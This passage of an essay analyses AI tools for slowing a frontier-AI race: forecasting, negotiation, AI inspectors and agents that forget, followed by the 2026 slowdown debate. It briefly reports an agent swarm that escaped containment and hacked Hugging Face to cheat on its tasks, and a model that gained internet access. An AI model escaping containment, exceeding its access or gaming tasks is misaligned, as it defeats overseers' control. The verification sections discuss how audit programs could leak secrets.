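Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), which introduces the series, also accepts that deep disagreements about values could remain even if the tools worked, and that progress could still be very fast.

### Forecasts

The forecasting system in Forethought's sketch would turn a vague question into a few precise ones. For each, it would look up how often similar events have happened, search for recent evidence and estimate a probability. It would then explain the result to the user.

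AI systems can already forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the human forecasts it used dated from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best AI forecasters with a team of ten professionals. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 in the summer of 2026, a gap that could easily be chance. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system in the summer of 2026.

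Forecasts can be scored this way only when the answers become known. A racing developer needs to know how much danger racing would add, and a forecast of that can't be scored directly. If the developers race and nothing goes wrong, the risk could have been 1% or 40%, and nobody will see what would have happened if they had slowed down. Forethought concedes that past frequencies are least helpful for some of the most important questions. A good record on questions about AI's abilities would give both sides some reason to trust the same system about the danger. But the sceptics and worriers in the 2023 study largely agreed about what AI would be able to do and still disagreed about the risk of catastrophe.

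A scenario-planning system would explore what might happen rather than estimate how likely it is. The user would describe a situation and a possible action, and AI systems would play the parties while another acted as game master and judged the results. After hundreds of runs, the system would report which small changes could lead to a different outcome. A government could use it to look for loopholes in a proposed pause before offering it to a rival. *Deep Future* describes a prototype that, according to its developer, took 15 minutes to complete a strategic analysis that would normally take several days. The game master is the weak point because a mistaken assumption there would affect every run. If 90 out of 100 runs ended in war, the reason could simply be that the game master was biased toward that outcome.

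### A clearer view of what rivals are doing

Sensemaking aids help people understand current events. Forethought sketches one that would let a reader click on any reported action to see the likely motives behind it and what it suggests about facts that are still hidden. The tool would keep a database on organisations and people, compare each news story with it and summarise the result.

Another sketch, which Forethought calls reliability tracking, would show how accurate a speaker's past statements on a subject were. This could make cheap talk about a slowdown more believable, because an executive who lied about a training run would have a visibly bad record. It works only if the lie would eventually be discovered and the executive would still need a good reputation by then.

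Public evidence also seldom shows what an unreleased model can do. Forethought admits that analysis would be most valuable where parties hide the most, and that the tool would give those parties more reason to choose carefully what they reveal. Even if the tool finds the truth, it could speed up the race, since a leader may cut corners when it learns how close its rival is.

One thing rivals need to know is whether the others would slow down too. In Forethought's sketch of fast facilitation, an AI mediator privately interviews 3 to 300 people, maps where they agree, and proposes statements until it finds one that most can accept. Forethought thinks this is fairly feasible and points to the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from 2024.

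Suppose such a mediator asks each of five companies whether it would slow down if the other four did, and publishes the answers only if all five say yes. No company risks looking weak by being the only one to agree, and a unanimous yes becomes common knowledge. Like any joint declaration, this could end the race in the payoff table when the chance of disaster is 50%, but not when it is 10%.

### Negotiators that find a deal

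In Forethought's sketch of automated negotiation, each party tells an AI delegate what it wants, and the delegate asks about anything unclear. The delegates then bargain through a neutral mediator, which can receive each side's secrets without passing them on. The mediator searches for terms that every side would like. Even ten yes-or-no issues allow 1,024 packages of terms, far more than human diplomats could discuss one by one.

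This could help when the parties would keep a deal but have no concrete proposal. It could also help when the stakes look indivisible, because a wide search might find a concession on another issue that would compensate the party that gives way.

Automated negotiation already works when little is at stake. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without asking the employees to approve any of them. In parallel trials, some employees had a weaker model. The stronger one got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price was $12. Employees with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair as the other employees did.

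A government whose AI negotiator is weaker than the other side's might accept bad terms without noticing, and a government aware of this risk might refuse to use an AI negotiator at all. AI companies would have an extra reason to distrust an AI mediator, since it might well run on a model that one of them had made.

Another limit comes from bargaining over private valuations, and better models would not remove it. Suppose company A would pay company B to delay a release by two months, so that A could finish its own safety tests. The delay would cost B between $0 and $100 million, and it would be worth between $0 and $100 million to A. Each company knows only its own figure and thinks every figure in the other's range is equally likely.

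A mediator asks A what the delay is worth to it and B what the delay would cost it, and if A's figure is higher, sets the price halfway between the two. If the true figures are 60 and 40, honest answers would lead to a deal at 50. But A can lower the price by naming a smaller figure, and B can raise it by naming a larger one. In one equilibrium, A names two-thirds of its true value plus 8.3, and B names two-thirds of its true cost plus 25. A then names 48.3 and B names 51.7, so they make no deal, although both would have gained from one.

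With these strategies, the companies reach a deal only if the delay is worth at least 25 more to A than it costs B. They miss about 44% of the deals that would benefit both. The missed deals are the ones with the smallest gains, so the companies lose only about 16% of the total possible benefit.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mediator's rule can secure every worthwhile deal when the two ranges overlap as they do here, either party may walk away, each reports whatever figure suits it, and nobody else adds money. For the figures above, no rule produces a larger average gain than splitting the difference. A more capable delegate would only get better at choosing which false figure to report.

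Each of the theorem's conditions can fail, which leaves ways around it. If an auditor could check B's accounts, B could no longer exaggerate its cost. If everyone knew that the delay was worth at least 60 to A and cost B at most 40, a fixed price of 50 would always work. Outside money could also help. Suppose the mediator charges A the figure that B names and pays B the figure that A names. Neither can then improve its own price by lying. With true figures of 60 and 40, A pays 40, B receives 60, and a sponsor supplies the missing 20. A public that benefits from the tests might think this money well spent. But A and B could conspire to name 100 and 0, so that A would pay nothing and the sponsor would pay B 100.

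Forethought acknowledges that, as such theorems imply, people will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, and hopes for a design in which this is rare or gains them little. That may be realistic, since people do not calculate as perfectly as the theorems assume.

### Making the deal hold

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt write that automated negotiation could help laboratories and nations "find and commit to" alternatives to racing. A negotiator can find an alternative, but the commitment has to come from elsewhere. In Project Deal it came from Anthropic, which had promised to let employees carry out whatever trades their agents made. In the example of the growing rival, a mediator could take less than a second to find a division that both sides preferred to fighting, but without a commitment to keep to it, B would still attack.

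AI arbitration comes closer to supplying the commitment. Forethought imagines contracts that send disputes to a neutral AI system, which gathers evidence, hears both sides, explains its ruling and releases money the parties have set aside. This deposit acts as a charge on racing. In the payoff table with a 10% chance of disaster, any deposit above 2.6 would make keeping the agreement worthwhile for a company as long as its rival kept it too.

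Forethought says that AI systems can already judge disputes in a basic way, but are not yet good at weighing conflicting evidence about real-world events. Courts would also have to respect the rulings, unless the contract could enforce itself. Between states, there may be no deposit large enough to restrain a government that expects to dominate the world.

Tools that make promises binding can also make threats binding. If A can irrevocably commit to paying B, it may also be able to commit itself to attacking B unless B pays. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that these tools could start a race to extort others, and that humanity could lock in choices before it is wise enough to make them.

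### Inspectors that reveal only a verdict

An AI auditor could reduce the conflict between transparency and security, because it could examine secrets without revealing them. In Forethought's sketch, two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions, such as whether a company has begun a training run above a certain size. The auditor searches the company's records and requests any that seem to be missing. It then reports to both sides its answers and how likely it is that nobody has hidden or altered the evidence, and its servers delete the records.

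*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version for rival countries. One country writes a program that checks the inputs and outputs of the other's AI systems, and the other country runs it. The program can send back only a tiny amount of information, such as "permitted" or "not permitted".

Each verdict carries at most one bit, which limits how fast a dishonest program could leak secrets. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, so a program that returned a million verdicts a day would need about 22,000 years to leak it. But a page of text is only about 16,000 bits, so the same program could leak a one-page training secret in under half an hour if nobody noticed the strange pattern of verdicts. Limiting the program to one verdict a day would stretch that to 44 years, and a daily verdict would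 still be frequent enough for most agreements.

False alarms are harder to deal with. If the program checks a million items a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, somebody has to review 1,000 false alarms a day. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a multinational committee could review them on computers cut off from any network, but its members would then see the sensitive material and could remember it.

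An AI auditor could also be confidently wrong if it sees only the files a company gives it. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), records that a company hands over on request are weaker evidence than the observations of auditors who work inside it. Tests of the company's models can raise suspicion but cannot prove a breach, partly because nobody can reliably predict how much a given amount of research should improve a model.

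Each side must also trust the machine the auditor runs on. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes secure hardware, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot read and that can certify which program is running. This lets auditors test a model without seeing it, but they still have to trust the company that made the hardware. American companies (Intel, AMD and Nvidia) make much of it, so Beijing might trust it less than Washington does.

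Verification can show that a party broke an agreement, but it does not punish that party. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) compares AI verification with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks for breaches but mainly leaves states to respond to them. Hardware that blocks forbidden workloads is an exception, because it enforces the rule as well as checking compliance. It could therefore help with a commitment problem, provided that the owner cannot disable it and has no other chips to use instead.

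### Agents that forget what they saw

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies what parties could do if they could prove that they had forgotten something. In one example, two countries on the brink of war let a general from each side inspect the other's bases. The generals see every weapon, negotiate on that basis, and then take a pill that erases what they learned. People cannot do this, but an AI agent in secure hardware could negotiate and then lose its memory of everything except the agreement. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes the same method for inventors, who must often reveal an idea to sell it and risk the buyer taking it without paying.

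Forgetting information can sometimes replace a promise not to use it. Schlegel and Sun give the example of a shopkeeper who charges a customer more on the second day if the customer paid willingly on the first, so careful customers hold back on the first day. In this example, the shopkeeper earns an average of 0.45 over the two days, but would earn 0.50 by forgetting who the customer was. Similarly, Saddam Hussein's government might have shown inspectors more if it had known they could not remember the way to his bedroom.

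The method removes only the temptation to exploit what the agents saw. Schlegel and Sun write that in theory war should not happen unless information is incomplete or preferences are misaligned, but this leaves out Powell's commitment problem, which forgetting does not solve. The agents also need a way to tell whether the weapons and files they saw were genuine. Even after the agents have forgotten everything else, the terms of a deal reveal some information. If B's agent returns with an agreement that gives A 80% of the prize, B can infer that A is stronger than B had thought, but not why.

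Early tests suggest that AI agents are not ready for this work. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) report that AI players of the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under such a guarantee. Bottazzi and Park suspected that the players didn't recognise when it was safe to talk. They then asked ten models to describe inventions to a possible buyer and scored how much each model revealed, from 0 to 1.

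| What the models learned about their surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| They were not in secure hardware | 0.30 |
| They were in secure hardware | 0.45 |
| They were in secure hardware, and a check confirmed it | 0.47 |
| They were in secure hardware, but a check failed | 0.09 |

A failed check made all ten models more secretive. A successful check made seven more open and three more secretive, although it should have made all ten more open. Those three models' caution was justified in one sense, because the experiment did not really use secure hardware. But the method would be useless if agents stayed silent even when it was safe to talk. Bottazzi and Park used models from early 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

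### Matching the tools to the causes

The table below assumes that each tool works as its designers intend. The last column describes what an observer would see if the tool worked but the race continued because of another cause. The table includes automated safety research, which Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also want to accelerate, because it acts on a cause that the information tools do not address. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety work makes pacing worthwhile at lower levels of danger.

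| Tool | Cause it acts on | What it leaves untouched | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and scenario planning | Ignorance or disagreement about the danger | Rivals' secrets, gains from racing, weak promises | Both sides accept the estimate and neither slows down |
| Sensemaking aids | Private information that leaves public traces | Unreleased models and most intentions | Everyone agrees who is ahead, and the race speeds up |
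| AI facilitation | Doubt about whether others would join a slowdown | Insincere answers, gains from racing alone | All the parties say yes, then keep racing |
| Automated negotiation | Lack of a proposal, or a prize that looks indivisible | Bluffing and enforcement | The parties like the terms but will not sign |
| AI arbitration with deposits | Promises that a company could break cheaply | Undetected breaches, states that nobody can fine | The loser ignores the ruling |
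| AI-run inspection | Detection lag, and fear that inspectors will steal secrets | Undeclared sites and the response to a breach | The inspector reports a breach and nothing happens |
| Agents that forget | Private information that a party would share if others could not exploit it | Later shifts in power, faked evidence | The agents find a deal and one side later breaks it |
| Automated safety research | Gains from racing that outweigh the danger | Rivals' secrets and intentions | Safety improves but developers race past it |

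These tools are at very different stages of development in December 2026. People can already use AI forecasters, facilitators and simple negotiators, while scenario planners exist as prototypes. Companies sell secure hardware, but there are only rough designs for an AI inspector that two hostile governments would both trust and for a negotiator secure enough for a treaty. Researchers have tested agents that forget, but only in games and simulated sales.

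### The route through the public

Supporters of forecasting and sensemaking have a strong reply to the table. A tool that does not directly change the racers' choice can still inform voters, regulators, investors and employees, who can change what the racers stand to gain. Forethought describes the first step when it says that widely shared analysis would create common knowledge and make secrets harder to exploit. The later steps, in which these groups act on the information and change the racers' incentives, need as much attention.

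The information first has to reach these people in a form they trust. Forethought expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users of its strategic tools at first, and the public to benefit through things like better journalism. Another of its sketches, which would help regulators more directly, is an AI system that compares an institution's public claims with its internal records and reports any mismatch without exposing the records. Forethought suggests such a system might have prevented the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Giving regulators access to the records of AI companies would probably require a new law.

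Better information leads to restraint only if the people who learn it want restraint, and they might not. Voters who discover that a foreign rival has almost caught up may demand more speed, much as fear of Soviet missiles led the United States to build more of its own. Investors who learn how much the winner could earn may invest more.

Those who do want restraint need enough power to change a company's choice. Suppose an investment fund owns equal shares in A and B, and the chance of disaster is 10%. Together the companies are worth 20 if both slow down, 16.2 if one races and 14.4 if both race. The fund gains when either company stops racing, whatever the other does, so a fund with enough votes could end the prisoner's dilemma. But its companies earn more when they compete less, so it would prefer both to slow down even if there were no danger, and competition authorities would have reason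 to be suspicious.

Employees can refuse to work on a race or leave. If a company would lose staff worth more to it than the 2.6 it gains by racing alone, it would do better to slow down with its rival. Signing a public statement, as many employees did in July, does an employer very little harm. If only the most cautious people resign, the company may keep racing with fewer employees left to object.

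Governments have more power than either group, though not over every rival. A large enough tax on racing would slow every company that had to pay it, but a foreign company would not have to. If that company kept racing, voters might prefer to drop the tax rather than lose their country's lead. Working through the public is therefore more promising for a race between companies in one country than for a race between states. It also takes time, and somebody could win the race before a law passes.

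Anyone who defends a tool on these grounds should be able to say who would act on its findings, what power they would use, and which rivals that power would apply to.

### Which tool to build first

Suppose a slowdown requires the parties to agree about the danger (probability 0.5), have adequate monitoring (0.6) and make binding promises (0.2). These numbers are invented. If the three conditions are independent, the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 6%.

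A forecasting project that raised the first figure to 0.8 would increase the chance of success to 9.6%. A project that raised the last figure by the same amount, to 0.5, would increase it to 15%. Even a perfect forecasting tool that made agreement certain would increase it to only 12%. The same improvement helps most where the chance is lowest, because meeting the other conditions doesn't lead to success if the weakest one fails.

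The project on promises adds 9 percentage points and the one on forecasting adds 3.6, so forecasting is the better buy if it costs less than 40% as much. The choice also depends on what would happen without the funder's money. Companies already have commercial reasons to build forecasting and negotiation tools. Forethought expects confidential monitoring and tools for public oversight to attract less investment, because they need a lot of money early on and many of their benefits go to everyone.

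The conditions may also depend on each other. Parties that agree about the danger may find it easier to accept binding rules. But a forecast could also make each party trust the other's promises less, if it convinces them that AI is dangerous partly because it would give one of them complete dominance. The danger could also be so great that every developer would stop once it knew, without monitoring or promises. In the next table, the second and third rows keep the overall chance of binding promises at 0.2 before either project begins.

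| How the conditions are related | Chance of success now | Agreement raised from 0.5 to 0.8 | Chance of binding promises raised by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 6% | 9.6% | 15% |
| Promises bind with probability 0.35 if the parties agree about the danger and 0.05 if they don't | 10.5% | 16.8% | 19.5% |
| Promises bind with probability 0.1 if the parties agree and 0.3 if they don't | 3% | 4.8% | 12% |
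| If the parties agree, there is a 20% chance that nothing else is needed | 14.8% | 23.7% | 22% |

In the first three rows, work on promises adds more than work on forecasting, although the gap narrows when agreement makes promises easier to keep. In the last row, forecasting adds more, because agreement alone is sometimes enough to make developers stop. With these figures, forecasting is the better choice when there is more than about a 15% chance that developers who understood the danger would stop even if they couldn't trust each other.

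## The 2026 efforts to slow frontier AI

The 2026 slowdown debate is a real case for applying the tests. At Davos in January, Hassabis and Amodei said they would favour a pause if everyone joined it. By December, the heads of the four leading American AI companies had all called for a slower pace. But the companies had announced no common limit, and two of them had released stronger models in November.

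### From Davos to December

According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), Anthropic said in June that developers should set up a way to slow down or pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. It also warned that a company slowing down alone could make things worse if less cautious rivals carried on. The July employee statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which the world still lacked. It did not ask any company to slow down. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it.

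That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. In September Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin lists both among the events that made the debate public.

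Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to do only the first of these on its own. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed publicly the same day. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed, but that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had come out against a slowdown two days earlier. Neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the plan, and President Trump soon called the fears behind it a hoax.

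OpenAI did pause on its own. It reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August.

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Around the time of a Chinese state visit that month, the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

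Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it set a record score on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score.

Amodei's sequel appeared on 30 November, with an outline for a law and a list of steps Anthropic would take without one. Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) describes these steps. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and will hold back general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. A week later, Amodei said he would back a pause only as part of a verifiable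 global freeze that included China, according to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026).

### What everyone knew and what they still disputed

After 12 September, everyone in the industry knew that the heads of all four leading companies had called for a slower pace, and each of the four knew that the others knew. The race should have ended that weekend if it had depended only on doubt about whether rivals would call for a slowdown.

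It was much less clear what they had agreed to. Amodei explains in his first essay that pacing does not mean halting training, and in the sequel he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet he had spoken in favour of a universal pause in January and did so again in December. These positions are consistent if he thinks a universal pause would be good but unattainable, although "undesirable" seems to go further than that. A rival deciding whether to slow down would need to know which slowdown he had in mind, since a six-week delay and a worldwide freeze require very different sacrifices.

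The agreement about the danger may have been just as loose. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Someone who believes both has good reason to want more care, but not necessarily to stop. Martin sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that somebody will build self-improving AI sooner or later. An executive who believes that may consider the danger very great and still think restraint would only change who causes it.

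Martin also reports that the companies seem to see themselves as in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, such an assurance would make no difference. Companies that would slow down with that assurance are in a stag hunt or a repeated game. If Martin has described them correctly, the result of the full-information test is hopeful for the American companies, and better monitoring could help a great deal.

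The sharpest disagreement about the danger was with people outside the four companies. Trump rejected the premise. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Decker (2026) accepts that AI carries risks but sees no realistic way for it to kill everyone for at least three years. The government's view matters more than Decker's because the government can force companies to slow down. Parekh recalls that in June it pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. So a forecast that changed Trump's mind might have done more for a slowdown than one that brought the companies' estimates closer together. But it might still not have led to a slowdown, because Trump could have accepted the danger and feared losing to China more.

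### Restraint that outsiders could not see

Outsiders can't see most of Anthropic's November measures. A rival can tell that no new model has gone on sale, but not whether Anthropic is keeping an unreleased model out of capability research for 14 days or delaying training until January.

The METR employees working inside Anthropic could in principle confirm both. But METR's pilot report on the companies' internal models came out nine weeks after the period it covered. At that speed, a rival would learn of a six-week delay only after it had ended. OpenAI's restraint would be even harder to confirm, because its assessors have less access.

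The companies also had no agreed way to measure speed, so two honest companies could each believe the other had broken a limit. OpenAI proposed a measure based on perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, and Amodei credited OpenAI for this in his sequel. With a shared measure, an evaluator could report a company's pace as a single number without describing its methods.

Nothing comparable exists between the United States and China. A hotline can stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it carries only what a government chooses to report and doesn't show how fast either country is developing AI.

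### Promises that wait for each other

A Lawfare article on antitrust law quotes a market-leading AI company that expects to "slow down or temporarily pause" if its closest rivals verifiably do so too. The promise covers the company's most profitable products. But if two companies make it, each can wait for proof that the other has slowed down, and both can keep training without breaking their word. To end the wait, one of them has to go first or both have to agree on a date.

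The companies' formal safety policies also depend on what rivals do, and can loosen as well as tighten in response. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped a promise to stop training more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards, partly because stopping alone would do little good if others carried on. Both changes protect a careful company from being overtaken by a careless one, but they also allow one careless company to lower the standards of the rest.

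*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a more dramatic promise from OpenAI's Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is safety-conscious enough and close enough to AGI. Altman praised Amodei's plan in September, but OpenAI continued to compete with Anthropic.

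The White House accord did not change this. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that it creates no legally binding rules, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government was considering giving it legal force. Anthropic calls its own November steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Amodei does say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a promise that depends entirely on Anthropic's own beliefs rather than on its rivals.

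Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds that an AI company has broken its promise can publish the finding, leaving customers, employees and rivals to react. If rivals respond by racing, that may be enough of a penalty, but if they were already racing, the company loses only some of its reputation.

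### When the law forbids the deal

American law generally forbids competing companies to agree to hold back their products, an obstacle that Fearon's states do not face. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs argue the public statements of 12 September amounted to an unlawful deal that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They cite the July employee statement as an earlier stage of that deal.

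The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Their lead lawyer warns that AI "could kill us all", but thinks private agreements between profit-seeking companies will make this more likely.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* had already described fears within the companies that working together on safety would attract regulators' attention. After the September statements, American competition specialists worried that a collective slowdown would be an illegal agreement between competitors (Loupia, 2026, *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*). Lawfare treats a coordinated pause as the hardest case because it may be both the most valuable form of safety cooperation and the one that most resembles a cartel.

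The payoff table shows how such a risk could keep a race going. At a 50% chance of disaster, each company gets 10 if both slow down and 7 if it races while the other slows down. If carrying out a joint slowdown also brings each company an expected legal cost of more than 3, a company does better to race even when it is certain that its rival will slow down. Antitrust law would then turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. A court is also unlikely to enforce a contract it considers illegal, so the companies would lose a possible enforcer.

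In September Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least enable them to talk. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies later asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", implying that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had already questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time.

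The request for an exemption is weak evidence either way. A cartel would want one, so his suspicion is understandable, but two companies that sincerely wanted to slow down together would need one too.

Antitrust law may not have been what stopped the companies. According to ABC News, Altman said that OpenAI could start addressing safety without waiting for legislation or an exemption. The companies also would not have to agree on anything if the government set one speed limit for all of them, which is roughly what Amodei asked for in November.

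### Should one company stop first?

A company that slows down alone breaks no antitrust law. In *Against SURA*, published at the start of November, Scott Alexander, who wrote *Meditations on Moloch*, argued against relying on unilateral slowdowns. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Alexander defines its supporters as people who think that companies and countries worried about AI must stop building it even if they expect others to race on, and that worried employees, including those who work on safety, should resign (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

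Alexander calls efforts to win a global pause Plan A and everything else Plan C. He supports Plan A but doubts that it will succeed, and thinks many of the futures that go well will come from Plan C. In Plan C, the companies that care most about safety stay ahead for as long as possible, then use their lead to make one very capable system safe. If those companies stopped today, they would have no lead to use. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves.

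Decker sides with Alexander, arguing that precautions are expensive, so a company can take them only while it has a lead and some market power. In Decker's view, if the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops its frontier training on its own terms and moves its researchers to safety work and products instead of firing them. It resumes training if its rivals do not follow. Defining a pause for one company is much easier than negotiating a definition for all of them, and the company can revise its terms later to suit others who join.

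The payoff table gives a rough idea of how much a company would risk in such a trial. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50%, both companies are racing, and A pauses for the first tenth of the race. If payoffs build up evenly and B joins when the trial ends, A gets 9.2 instead of 4. If B doesn't join and A resumes, A gets 3.8. The trial is worthwhile if B has more than about a 4% chance of joining. But if A never catches up, and earns at a rate of 3 instead of 4 after resuming, it gets 2.9 from a failed trial, and B's chance of joining has to be more than 17%. Much of the dispute between Alexander and Irving is about how much lasting damage a short pause would do.

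Irving also disputes that getting a company to promise to pause if others do must be easier than getting it to pause now. A company can make the conditional promise without giving anything up today. But to keep it, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, and Irving observes that companies seldom act on such evidence.

Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B has slowed down. Each month, an evaluator may report that B started no large training run. The chance of such a report is 90% if B has slowed down and 50% if B is racing, because racing companies don't start a large run every month. One clean report raises A's confidence that B has slowed down to 64%. That is enough to justify slowing down when the chance of disaster is 40%, since A then needs 60%. If A's board wants to be 95% sure before it gives up revenue,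 it needs six clean reports in a row, assuming that the months are independent. A promise to slow down if others "verifiably" do so doesn't specify which of these standards the company will use, so a reluctant board can always ask for another month of reports.

OpenAI's September pause fits Irving's account. The company stopped because one of its own models had done something alarming, not because it had worked out what Anthropic would do next. One weakness of Irving's plan is that rivals may just wait for the pause to end if they know it will end when nobody follows, as firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model wait for proof that the other has stopped.

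Alexander's plan depends on having a lead that can be used up. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to end up at less than a month. The plan also depends on the safety-minded companies pausing together at the last moment, when a company that cheats has little left to lose from its rivals' response. If they cannot arrange a pause now, when there is more time to catch cheating, there is little reason to expect one then.

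Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Plan C is equivalent to an openly nationalistic race. In both cases, people who think of themselves as the good side accelerate to get there before the bad side. Buterin asks what would happen if everyone behaved this way, and the result is a race in which each company believes it is the careful one. An outsider would also struggle to tell a company following Plan C from one that simply wants to win, at least until the final pause.

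Mowshowitz's position lies between the two. He agrees that many of the good outcomes would come through Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that moderate steps to stop alone would harm Plan C much, and thinks they might help it.

Rivals copied at least one unilateral step in 2026. Anthropic promised on 12 September to admit embedded evaluators, Altman said within days that OpenAI would do the same, and by Amodei's account the White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Amodei attributes this kind of imitation to competition for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Admitting evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with giving up months of progress, so this example does not show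 that rivals would copy a long pause.

### Money and China

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when their leaders called for a slowdown. OpenAI put off its offering for the year because of its safety concerns, while Anthropic went ahead at $83 a share. Technology shares fell in the week after Amodei's essay, as one would expect if investors were counting on a fast race. Martin notes that AI investment may reach 2.5% of American economic output in 2027, so the government also had reason to dislike a slowdown.

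Investors did not always punish restraint, however. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on 30 November, after it announced the 14-day wait and the delay to its next model. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought that better security or influence over a future law was worth the six weeks. Still, the rise counts against the claim that shareholders make any slowdown impossible.

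Rivalry with China gave both Anthropic and the White House a reason not to wait too long. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and must not squander their advantage in computing power. Amodei wants to negotiate with Beijing while keeping the export controls that limit China's supply of chips. He estimates that American companies are seldom more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Beijing could see a joint slowdown on these terms as a request to stay behind. China would gain something from it, because the American lead would stop growing. But China would have to trust the United States not to speed up again later with far more chips, which is a commitment problem.

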